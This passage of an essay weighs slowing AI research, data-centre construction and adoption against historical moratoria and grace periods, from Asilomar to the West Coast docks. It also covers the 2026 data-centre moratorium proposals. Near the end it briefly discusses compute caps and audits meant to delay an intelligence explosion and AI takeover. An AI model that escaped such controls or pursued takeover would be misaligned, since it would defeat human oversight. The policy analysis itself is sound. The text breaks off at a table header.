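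### How costlier computing would slow adoption

A shortage of computing power affects employers directly, unlike a halt in training. If demand kept growing, limits on data centres would raise the price of running a model.

How much costlier computing would slow job loss depends on how close the price of using AI is to the cost of a worker. Suppose a customer service call costs $5 with a human and 40 cents with AI. If the price of computing doubles, the AI call costs 80 cents and the human still loses the work. But if a bookkeeper charges $600 to close a company's monthly accounts, and an AI agent that works on them for hours costs $450, the same doubling raises the agent's cost to $900 and the bookkeeper keeps the client. Costlier computing would mainly protect people whose work takes AI a lot of computing, and would do little for people in call centres.

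The protection weakens as models become more efficient. If the computing power needed for a task halves every year, doubling its price once delays adoption by one year, and tripling it delays adoption by about 19 months. To keep the bookkeeper's job safe, the price would have to keep doubling every year. Slower research could also slow job loss by delaying these efficiency gains, since much research aims to make models cheaper to run. Restricting both computing power and efficiency research would have a much longer effect than restricting either alone.

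AI companies would also decide whether a shortage of computing power affected their research or their customers. If they cut computing power for research and kept prices the same, employers would notice no change. If they raised prices, a hospital using AI to read scans would pay more, as would a firm using it to replace clerks, whereas a tax could be limited to certain uses.

Rules can slow adoption without changing prices. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that regulation can speed up or hold back the spread of a technology, and he wants governments to promote it. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* also favors promoting the spread of AI, but for national security reasons, since an American lead in frontier models may matter little if Chinese factories make better use of their own models. Attempts to protect workers by slowing adoption will therefore face opposition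 from people who would not have objected to slower research.

### Can progress outrun its benefits?

A more ambitious argument is that society would lose almost nothing by slowing research. Firms, careers and governments take years to adjust, so an economy can absorb new technology only so fast. Faster progress brings more disruption but little extra benefit, because each new model arrives before the previous one has been absorbed. If this is right, it removes the main objection to a slowdown. One proposal based on this argument would have limited growth in the computing power used to train the largest models to 58% a year, which would have delayed GPT-4's release from 2023 to 2029.

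The argument shares its premise with Kapoor and colleagues, and the evidence on adoption supports that premise. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because firms don't have to adopt each model in turn. A company that first adopts AI in 2027 will start with a 2027 model, just as many countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines everywhere.

Slow adoption delays the benefit of a better model without removing it. Suppose an older model would make an economy 10% richer, a newer one would make it 15% richer, and either would take eight years to absorb. If both are on sale today, firms choose the newer one and the economy is 15% richer in eight years. If a slowdown holds the newer model back for five years, the economy is 10% richer after eight years and 15% richer only after thirteen.

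Some benefits of AI require hardly any organisational change. A programmer or mathematician can use a new model the day it comes out, and nearly half of American workers started using AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, without waiting for their employers to reorganise.

The argument's claim about harm is also doubtful. If firms are too slow to benefit much from new models, they should also be too slow to replace many workers with them. Extra progress brings disruption without benefits only if the harm arrives faster than the gains, which can happen. A criminal can use a new model to break into a hospital's computers within days, while the hospital takes years to use the same model to treat patients better. Employers may likewise stop hiring trainees as soon as they expect AI to do the work, long before it makes their firms more productive.

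The argument holds for harms that spread quickly, and it gives some support to slowing research for the sake of young workers. It doesn't show that a slowdown would have few downsides. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake and would rather speed up the slow parts. In their medical example, that would mean finding faster and more efficient ways to test drugs.

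### The three targets compared

The best target for workers is not always the best one for regulators or for public debate.

| What slows down | Jobs | Regulators' knowledge | Public debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability progress | Little change at first in jobs that existing models can do; smaller losses later, and perhaps more hiring of beginners if employers expect a long slowdown | Findings about current models stay relevant for longer, but regulators learn nothing about abilities that no model has yet | More time before AI can make changes that are hard to reverse; less pressure to use that time |
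| Adoption | The most direct effect, and governments can aim it at particular occupations | Less evidence from real use, unless trials continue | Fewer changes become permanent before people decide, but people have less experience of AI to judge it by |
| Construction of data centres | Delays the uses of AI that need the most computing power; does little for call-centre staff | Little direct effect; new models may arrive more slowly if companies cut research first | Gives local residents a decision they can influence, but tends to turn the debate towards electricity bills |

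## What earlier moratoria and grace periods produced

Scientists, governments and unions have gained time to adapt before. Their experience is a test of the two main objections to a slowdown, that people rarely use extra time well and that delay helps those who are already organised. Six cases have enough evidence to compare. In three of them, scientists or governments had to write rules for a new branch of biology. In the other three, workers and firms had to cope with cheap imports or new machines, which is closer to what a bookkeeper faces from AI.

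### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In April 1974 a committee led by Berg agreed to ask all researchers to pause experiments that used animal tumour viruses or that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Time's *Doomsday* compares the appeal to a few physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop colleagues publishing atomic data.

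The scientists had only to judge the risks and agree on precautions. About 150 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued the guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The guidelines banned a few experiments and required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier of those still allowed. The moratorium had lasted about seven months, and the guidelines came two years after the appeal.

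Nobody learned how dangerous the experiments were during the seven-month moratorium, because nobody was doing them. The NIH later tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. In the memoir of Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, the chapter on winding down the rules covers 1979 to 1981. The moratorium led to cautious rules, and research done under them taught the NIH enough to relax them. This fits Gans's argument that regulators often learn about a technology's harms only when people use it.

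Scientists still disagree about whether the pause was necessary. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA escaping a laboratory, but that could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never much danger. James Watson, who had signed the appeal, came to regret it. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Berg, asked late in life whether he regretted speaking out, did not want to answer.

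Others objected that the scientists had kept too much of the decision for themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. The meeting also left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, stopped the riskier experiments in the city and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board heard scientists from both sides for months, and in January 1977 it recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. This review, which took about half a year, comes closer than anything else in the six cases to the informed public debate that Habermas wanted.

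The pause did not stop people from preparing to profit. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of its inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Two years later Genentech was racing university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team working with natural human genes had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. Genentech and its partners, who won the race, built their gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently.

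### Britain's embryo law, 1982–1990

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. Doctors and scientists there continued embryo research and fertility treatment, with no general pause, while the country argued about what to allow. The case shows how long a careful public decision took and what made such a long wait possible.

In July 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its report came out in July 1984, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008). The committee proposed a licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos beyond 14 days after fertilisation, which is about when the first trace of the body's structure appears. Three of its sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

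Parliament nearly banned embryo research in 1985. A bill to outlaw it won a large majority at an early stage that February and failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. The research councils and doctors' bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme, which gave scientists five years to show that they could keep to limits. In 1990 the government put two versions of the crucial clause to Parliament, one permitting research and one forbidding it, and let members vote as they wished. The House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research.

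Parliament could also act quickly. It banned commercial surrogacy within about six months of newspaper reports in January 1985 that a British woman had been paid to carry a baby for a foreign couple. Critics called the law a panic measure.

The slower law has the better reputation. A UK Government *Memorandum to the Health Committee* (2014) says the law has "stood the test of time well" in a fast-moving field. The legal scholar Emma Cave calls the Warnock report a pioneering model for other countries, and notes that the licensing authority has survived proposals to abolish it. Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, written partly by a clinical embryologist, credits the 14-day rule with giving embryology credibility and letting embryologists work without censure. People who believed that embryos deserved full protection lost, but in an open vote after years of argument.

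The 14-day limit was also easy to keep, because for decades nobody could grow an embryo that long. Two teams first came close in 2016, more than thirty years after the committee proposed the limit. Now that the rule restricts real experiments, scientists want to change it, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics set out the calls for reform in June 2026.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, 1998–2004

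The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998 without passing a law to do so. Five national governments, the European Commission, or both held up each application, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. In June 1999 the five governments announced that they would keep blocking approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it from farm to shop.

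The Commission therefore had a clear task, but it was slow to complete it. In July 2000 environment ministers backed continuing the halt until the Commission had prepared proposals, and the Commission assured the United States that these would come by the end of the year. They came in July 2001, according to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology. The halt continued even after the EU passed the rules in 2003. The Commission approved the EU's next GM product, a type of sweetcorn, in May 2004, a month after the rules took effect. It acted alone because ministers still could not agree.

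The United States, Canada and Argentina called the EU's five-and-a-half-year halt protectionism, while the EU said it needed the time to collect data and update its rules (Our World Is Not For Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*). The US trade representative's office (USTR) counted more than 25 products that had been waiting, some since 1998. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that, despite the EU's denials, there had been a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused undue delay (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*).

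CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium* reports that by then the EU had decided on ten applications and was reviewing more than thirty others. American industry groups said the halt had cost exporters about $300 million a year. Just Food's *WTO trade ruling is expected to favour GM foods* describes the direct economic effect as comparatively small.

The EU got its rules, but many Europeans remained hostile to GM food. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of approved GM crops, and more than half did. People who wanted labels so that shoppers could choose would call the halt a success, while those who expected labels to make GM crops acceptable would call it a failure. Environmental groups gained from the delay. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have argued that European pesticide makers did too, because American companies led in the GM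 seeds that would have reduced the Europeans' sales.

### Temporary protection from imports

The "escape clause" in American trade law is a long-standing way to give workers time to adapt. It lets an industry seriously injured by imports ask for temporary tariffs or quotas (limits on quantity). Under the law, the protection succeeds if the industry can compete after it ends, or if workers and capital have moved to other uses in an orderly way. The industry must submit an adjustment plan when it applies (Bown and McCulloch, 2005, *U.S. Trade Policy and the Adjustment Process*).

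Protected firms mostly failed to become competitive. *Has Trade Protection Revitalized Domestic Industries?* (Kaplan, 1986), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, examined textiles and clothing, steel, footwear and cars, and found that protection had not revitalised any of them. Shoe quotas covered only Taiwan and South Korea, so imports from other countries made up the difference, and Korean firms avoided some of the limits by using less leather in their trainers. Quotas on Japanese cars raised American output by 5% at most. They also encouraged Japanese carmakers to sell larger and more expensive models, the most profitable part of the market for American firms.

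Protection gave firms money but little extra reason to spend it on modernising. Kaplan points out that a machine that cuts costs by 10% does so with or without a tariff, and a company with less competition may feel less need to take the risk of buying it. U.S. Steel bought an oil company in 1982. In 1984 Congress tried to prevent such spending by requiring protected steel companies to reinvest their cash flow in steel, and also asked them to retrain workers. The limits on steel imports expired in March 1992, and by June the companies had filed 84 complaints of unfair trading against producers from 21 countries.

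The study that reports these complaints nevertheless defends the policy. *Trade Protection and Industrial Revitalization*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, argues that protecting steel in the 1980s was justified because a deep recession and an overvalued dollar were permanently destroying capacity. Waiting makes sense when the trouble is temporary, but AI will not become less capable when economic conditions improve.

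Delay can even harm the people it is meant to help. Bown and McCulloch show that higher prices may attract new firms into a shrinking industry, putting more pressure on existing plants and their workers. The American steel tariffs of 2002, for example, helped newer mills that melt scrap more than they helped the old integrated producers. A pause in AI could have a similar effect if it kept salaries up in a threatened occupation and students continued to train for it.

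Governments also find it hard to end protection on time. Suppose a government promises to lift a tariff in three years so that a company will modernise. If the company hasn't modernised by then, lifting the tariff would harm the government more, through lost jobs and votes, than extending it would, so the government extends it. The company can foresee this and avoid spending money on modernising. *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Matsuyama, 1990) analyses a game of this kind. One of its equilibria delivers the best possible temporary protection, but it relies on a threat that the government and the company would both rather renegotiate when the time came.

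Robert Lawrence and Paula DeMasi studied 16 manufacturing industries, nearly all those that received escape-clause protection between 1950 and 1983, for a book edited by Gary Hufbauer and Howard Rosen. Lincicome (2017) reports in *Doomed to Repeat It* that one industry expanded after protection ended, 11 shrank, and the results for the other four were inconclusive. Eight of the 12 industries whose protection had expired asked for more. Lincicome, a trade lawyer writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, regards this record as damning.

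It is damning if the aim was to save the industries. But the law also allows for an orderly decline, which may be the better test for workers. Golding (1982), in *The Effectiveness of Escape Clause Relief in Promoting Adjustment to Import Competition*, looked at five industries that won protection between 1955 and 1961. Carpets, sheet glass and steel cutlery shrank, bicycles modernised, and watches did some of both. Workers in the shrinking industries were fairly old, and Golding thinks protection probably slowed the decline enough to let some of them retire instead of losing their jobs. The bicycle industry was the one clear success, but many of its workers fared badly because the three largest makers each closed their plants in the 1950s and moved to other states.

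Lincicome averages four studies to estimate that this protection cost consumers about $620,000 a year in 2017 dollars for each job saved. The country lost less than that, because much of the money went to other Americans. In 21 highly protected industries in 1990, consumers lost $32 billion, but producers gained $16 billion and the government collected $6 billion, leaving a net loss of about $10 billion. Even a third of $620,000 would have been several times a factory worker's pay. Hufbauer and Rosen's *Trade Policy for Troubled Industries* (1986) proposed declining tariffs instead of quotas, with the revenue going to help workers adjust.

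### The end of textile quotas, 1995–2005

Textiles and clothing had the longest grace period of all. The United States began limiting imports of cotton goods in 1956, and by the 1970s most rich countries had quotas on clothing from poor ones. Ending them was politically difficult. Congress several times came close to overriding presidential vetoes of bills to tighten them, according to a later study by the Congressional Budget Office. In the trade agreement that created the WTO, rich countries finally promised to bring the sector under normal trade rules over ten years, in four steps:

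| Date | Share of imports brought under normal rules | Running total | Increase in the growth rate of remaining quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1995 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% | 33% | 25% |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% | 51% | 27% |
| 1 January 2005 | 49% | 100% | none left |

Half of the change was supposed to come before the last day, but much less did, because each importing country could choose which products to free first and did not have to include any that had quotas. The United States and the EU began mostly with goods they had never restricted and left the sensitive clothing until the end.

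The growth rates did not help much where quotas were tightest. A quota growing by 6% a year before the phase-out grew by 6.96% a year in the first stage, 8.7% in the second and 11.05% in the third, so it more than doubled over the decade. A quota that started at 1% a year grew by only about 16% over the same period. The most protected firms therefore saw the least change before the deadline, although they had the most to prepare for. Importing countries could also request extra protection during the phase-out, and Bown and McCulloch count 24 American petitions between 1995 and 2001.

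Employment in the American clothing industry fell from about 800,000 to under 300,000 during the ten-year grace period, as production moved to Mexico, Central America and other places that the quotas restricted less or not at all. The grace period slowed only one cause of the decline.

When the quotas ended in January 2005, imports from China jumped. Shipments of some kinds of clothing to the United States rose more than tenfold in a few months. The EU negotiated new limits with China in June, and by late summer tens of millions of garments that retailers had already ordered were stuck in European ports. The United States got its own limits in November. The new limits lasted until the end of 2007 in Europe and 2008 in the United States, giving some industries another two or three years of protection.

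The new limits did expire, ending a system that had lasted for decades. The ten years worked as a way to open trade, because a distant date in a binding treaty was easier to accept than an immediate one and harder to escape when it arrived. James Harrigan and Geoffrey Barrows found that the prices of Chinese clothing that had been under quota fell by 38% in 2005. But the ten years mostly failed to prepare firms and workers for open trade.

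The quotas protected some firms in exporting countries as well as factory owners in Carolina. Amit Khandelwal, Peter Schott and Shang-Jin Wei (2013) found that China's government had given many export licences to inefficient firms, often state-owned ones, and that newcomers quickly took their business once the licences ended.

### Mechanisation on the West Coast docks, 1960

The dockers' case comes closest to what supporters of a slowdown want for workers. Since the 1930s the dockers' union on the US Pacific coast had limited the size of loads and required more men than many jobs needed. These rules slowed mechanisation, and the employers wanted them gone. After several years of talks, the union's leader, Harry Bridges, agreed in October 1960 to give up the rules in exchange for money rather than defend them until they collapsed.

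The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement ran for five and a half years from January 1961. Employers could bring in machines and use smaller gangs. In return, they paid $29 million into a fund and promised not to lay off any fully registered docker because of these changes. If work ran short, the fund would top up weekly pay. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years received $7,920, and one who left at 62 could take the same sum early, as $220 a month for three years.

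Both sides did what they had promised. The economist Paul Hartman found in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that output per hour rose by roughly 40% in five years under the agreement, and that employers saved far more than they had paid. Many of the early savings came from bigger loads and fewer men rather than from machines, and Bridges ended up demanding that employers mechanise faster to spare his members the heavy lifting. Nobody needed the pay guarantee, because trade grew and older men retired.

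That growth makes the success harder to interpret, because the agreement might have looked worse in a recession, when dockers would have had to rely on the guarantee. The larger shock also came later, as container ships took over in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The two sides had renewed the agreement in 1966 with larger retirement payments, but in 1971 the dockers began a strike that lasted 134 days in all, partly over who would pack the containers.

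The benefits went to dockers who were already fully registered. Those with partial registration, and casual workers with none, did not have the same guarantees, and young men who would once have found work on the docks had to look elsewhere. The objection about organised incumbents clearly applies here, although these incumbents included manual workers, who did well because they could stop work at every port on the coast.

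### The cases side by side

| Case | What slowed, and for how long | Who had to do what | Did they do it? | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments, for about 7 months | Scientists and the NIH had to agree on safety rules | Yes, within two years | Scientists, who kept control of most decisions; Genentech |
| British embryo law | Almost nothing; the decision took 8 years | A committee and then Parliament had to set limits | Yes | Embryologists and IVF patients |
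| EU halt on GM crops | New approvals, for about 5½ years | The EU had to write labelling and tracing rules | Yes, but late | Opponents of GM crops; perhaps pesticide makers |
| US import protection | Foreign competition, often for a few years and in textiles for decades | Firms had to modernise, or workers had to move | Firms seldom did; some workers retired | Owners and workers in protected firms; some foreign producers |
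| Textile quotas | Free trade, for 10 years | Governments had to remove quotas in stages; firms had to prepare | Governments did, mostly at the end; many firms did not survive | Holders of export licences; clothing firms sheltered from China |
| West Coast docks | Job losses from mechanisation, for 5½ years and then longer | Employers had to pay; the union had to give up its rules | Yes | Registered dockers and shipping companies |

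People used the time best where those who had to do the work also wanted the delay to end. Biologists wanted to get back to their experiments, so they had good reason to agree on rules quickly. The dock employers could use their machines only if they paid. By contrast, a protected shoe company had to prepare for the end of a delay that it profited from. The European halt was a mixed case. The Commission, which had to write the rules, wanted approvals to resume, but some of the governments that had demanded the rules were happy to wait.

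A task small enough to finish also helped. Officials can complete a set of laboratory guidelines, a licensing law or a labelling scheme, and a legislature can pass it. Becoming competitive with South Korea and preparing the workforce are more open-ended goals. The three biology cases are therefore good evidence that governments can use time to write rules for AI, but poor evidence that they would use it to help displaced workers.

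The dockers' case is better evidence about workers, and unlike the trade cases, it had money set aside from the start. American steel companies were supposed to retrain people out of their own funds, and the textile agreement left help for workers to each government. The dockers also had a say in the terms. In most of the trade cases, the benefits for workers depended on what firms did with their higher profits.

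A fixed end date was neither necessary to end a pause nor enough to make firms prepare. The DNA moratorium had no end date but ended in seven months. The textile agreement had a firm one, which governments met a few years late, but it did not make firms prepare. Firms have even less reason to prepare for a deadline that governments can postpone, and Colombia's government cut its tariffs quickly partly because of this worry.

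Organised groups gained something in every case, whether or not anyone used the time well. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because they might also have gained from faster change. Without the agreement, shipping companies would probably have mechanised after a few bitter strikes and kept the $29 million.

### Why six cases do not give a success rate

The success rate among these cases is a poor estimate of the chance that slowing AI would work, first because the cases are not a random sample. Asilomar is famous because it seemed to work, and writers who want scientists to regulate themselves keep citing it. Economists studied trade protection for steel and shoes because it was expensive and controversial. Historians are less likely to have studied a pause that ended quietly and achieved nothing.

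Even six randomly chosen cases would be very weak evidence of how often moratoria and grace periods succeed. If three succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

Lawrence and DeMasi avoided part of this problem by studying nearly every industry that received escape-clause protection, but the success rate they found depends heavily on how success is defined. If an industry has to grow after protection ends, the rate is 1 in 16, or 6%. If it only has to manage without asking for more protection, the rate is 4 in 12, or 33%. If a gentle decline counts, most of the 11 shrinking industries might qualify, but judging that would require finding out what happened to their workers.

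Many of the industries that received a delay would probably have shrunk whatever the government did. Kaplan reports that industries filed 53 petitions under the escape clause between 1975 and 1984, and that presidents restricted imports in only 13 of those cases. The industries in those 13 cases had convinced the trade commission that imports had seriously injured them. Golding adds that in carpets and glass the main threat was a new American product, which no tariff could keep out, and warns that the five industries do not represent all escape-clause cases.

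These cases are more useful for showing how a delay can go wrong than for estimating how often delays succeed. Steel companies spent the profits from protection on other things, and rich countries left the hard part of the textile agreement until the last day. AI companies or governments could do the same.

### How AI differs

The number of people who must cooperate depends on whether the slowdown applies to training or adoption. Only a handful of companies train frontier models in the United States, so a pause in training would involve fewer decision-makers there than Asilomar did. But AI companies have customers, investors and a Chinese competitor a few months behind, whereas most of the biologists depended on public grants and nobody had a product to sell in 1974. Slowing adoption would involve millions of employers, which makes it more like the trade cases, where suppliers outside the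 quotas filled the gap. If one company's AI tools were in short supply, customers would similarly switch to another company's or download a model.

The speed of progress is a bigger difference. METR's time horizon for AI doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly quadruple in seven months, the time between Berg's appeal and the end of Asilomar, and grow about a hundredfold in the two years that passed before the NIH issued its guidelines. Over the eight years Britain took to pass its embryo law, it would double nearly 27 times, though the trend can't sensibly be extended that far. Parliament could take that long because embryology moved slowly and the committee's limit lay well beyond what any laboratory could do. AI might reach a limit set just beyond today's best models before a committee had finished its report.

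This makes the biology cases less encouraging than they first appear, unless the slowdown covers the technology itself. Britain did not need to slow embryo research to debate it. A government that wanted a Warnock committee for AI would have to work much faster, decide on principles that do not depend on what current models can do, or hold the models back while it worked.

AI is also much broader than any of these technologies. Labelling GM maize required one set of rules for one kind of product, whereas an AI regulator has to consider hospitals, schools, courts and banks at the same time. The dockers worked in one trade on one coast, where one union and one employers' association could sign an agreement for nearly everybody. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and a clerk in an insurance office has no work rules to bargain with.

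The breadth of a change matters most for where displaced workers go. A carpet weaver in 1962 or a docker in 1965 could retire or look for work in a growing economy with demand for other skills, where a few thousand more applicants made little difference. If AI reduced hiring in accounting, customer service and programming in the same few years, people leaving each occupation would compete for many of the same jobs. They would all need a guarantee like the port fund's, which nobody had to draw on.

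## How a slowdown could be tied to adaptation

The dock employers were able to bring in machines by paying into a fund for the men those machines would replace. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a comparable exchange for AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes a plan to "give democracy a chance to catch up" by barring companies from building more data centres until Congress passes laws to protect workers and the public.

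### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction on the day it became law, even at half-finished sites. It would cover any data centre that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any other data centre above 20 megawatts (about the average demand of 16,000 American homes) that has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing.

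The bill would also stop upgrades. It doesn't define "upgrade", but its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so the ban might cover replacing old chips with new ones. That would slow AI much more than a ban on new buildings alone, because companies could not improve the sites they already have.

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws ensuring that:

1. the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
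2. workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
3. new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

Even then, the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next, so the conditions are closer to a starting position for negotiation than to a legal test.

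The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws yet, so the ban would at first apply to allies as well as China.

Sanders wants to give Congress time to debate guardrails (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the bill doesn't set Congress a timetable. The energy secretary must publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water and energy use, pollution and noise, and on the jobs and wages it provides. The commerce secretary must enforce the export ban. The bill doesn't require anyone to count the jobs that AI eliminates or plan a retraining system, and it provides no money for either. It also has no end date, so how long the slowdown lasts depends entirely on when Congress acts.

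The AI Data Center Moratorium Act is unlikely to pass soon. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). At the end of August, the House and Senate versions were both still in committee (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

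### Who would want to end the moratorium

At present, legislators close to the AI industry lose nothing by ignoring bills to help workers. Under a moratorium on new data centres, they would need a new law before anyone could build, so they might accept help for workers in exchange. But legislators who want fewer data centres would have a reason to vote against that law, however much it helped workers.

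Suppose each group in the Senate values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Industry's allies | Workers' allies | Opponents of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moratorium and no help for workers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The moratorium continues indefinitely | −10 | +1 | +5 |
| A law helps workers and ends the moratorium | −4 | +6 | +2 |

Once the moratorium is in force, the industry's allies and the workers' allies both prefer the law, while opponents of data centres prefer to keep the moratorium.

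Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Passing the moratorium would take 60 votes from the workers' allies and the opponents of data centres, which leaves at most 40 senators for the industry. Replacing it with the law would take 60 votes from the workers' allies and the industry's allies, which leaves at most 40 opponents of data centres. Both votes can succeed only if at least 20 senators care more about helping workers than about stopping construction. With fewer, if the moratorium passed, more than 40 opponents of data centres could block the law meant to replace it.

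The wording of the second condition makes this worse. No law could ensure that nobody ever loses a job to AI, so a senator who liked the moratorium could always say that Congress had not done enough. It would be harder to dispute whether Congress had set up a wage insurance scheme with a stated budget.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* (2025) objects that a moratorium creates a veto point, which politicians could use to cripple the industry or make it pay "politically connected interests". That describes the bargain fairly, but whether it is a fault depends on who gets paid. Building unions are well organised and the third condition promises them work, so they might settle for a law that gave them data-centre contracts but did very little for clerks.

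### New York's narrower pause

New York already has a pause tied to a specific task. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul suspended some state environmental permits for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the suspension lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes studying how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline.

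The pause halted projects worth $10 billion, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that data centres that would need nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May.

The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which would stop new permits for data centres above 20 megawatts for a year, add labour protections and set new electricity and water rates (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul had not signed it when she issued her order, which was partly meant to give officials time to study the bill, according to Facilities Dive. Her order's higher threshold still allows several proposed data centres to go ahead, and CNHI quotes a call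 for rules on those between 5 and 50 megawatts.

New York's pause is more likely to end cleanly than the federal moratorium would be, because it only requires one agency to finish one study. But that study is about electricity and the environment, so it may help a town plan its water supply but does nothing for a bookkeeper in Buffalo, whose employer can use AI running in Virginia. Although fourteen other states had considered restrictions by August (The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*), developers can still build wherever no restriction has taken effect.

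Representative Ro Khanna, who appeared with Sanders in California, opposes a moratorium and wants the United States to follow a "Singapore model" for steering data centre growth (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *‘Slow this thing down’*). But Singapore's policy began with a pause. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, then reopened applications in 2022 and made companies compete for limited capacity.

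### Three ways to pace research

Other designs would slow AI research directly. Leicht divides them into three types and wants governments to prepare all three, to use in sequence:

- **Input limits** reduce the resources that developers put into better models, especially computing power.
- **Safety gates** make developers meet a safety standard before they go further.
- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress in a given time.

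Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could get round them fairly easily. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) try to make such a limit enforceable. Each company would log everything its chips do, classify the work by whether it improves AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. The government or the companies would then cap the share of computing that goes to capability research. Without the logs, a company could hide this research among its other work.

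Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, by about a year. They say governments should use that year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement, because a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. Few other proposals specify how the added time should be used.

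Moving computing power from research to customers could speed up job losses during a slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, giving customers about 2.7 times as much. A cap on research computing power that is meant to help workers would also need a limit or tax on customer use.

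The AI Futures Project describes a safety gate in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government keeps that risk below a limit such as 1% a month. Such a gate gives workers no predictable amount of time to adapt, because a perfectly safe model that can do a paralegal's job would pass at once.

In his second essay, Amodei proposes a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It says this would benefit society at large because the public would probably get to use each model before companies used it to speed up research.

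Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* how much these waits would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment, would delay the first by two weeks and the second by four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay is roughly one waiting period for the first milestone and two for the second because companies would have to wait again after each big improvement.

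Anthropic's six-week training delay gains much less time. Lifland estimates the gain at two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses little progress.

### What workers could do with the time

Workers change occupations slowly. The next table applies Lehr and Restrepo's rates for routine jobs (2.7% a year, or 4.7% with retirement) to each of these delays.

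| Design | Estimated delay | What it delays | Workers who change occupation in that time, per 1,000 | With retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
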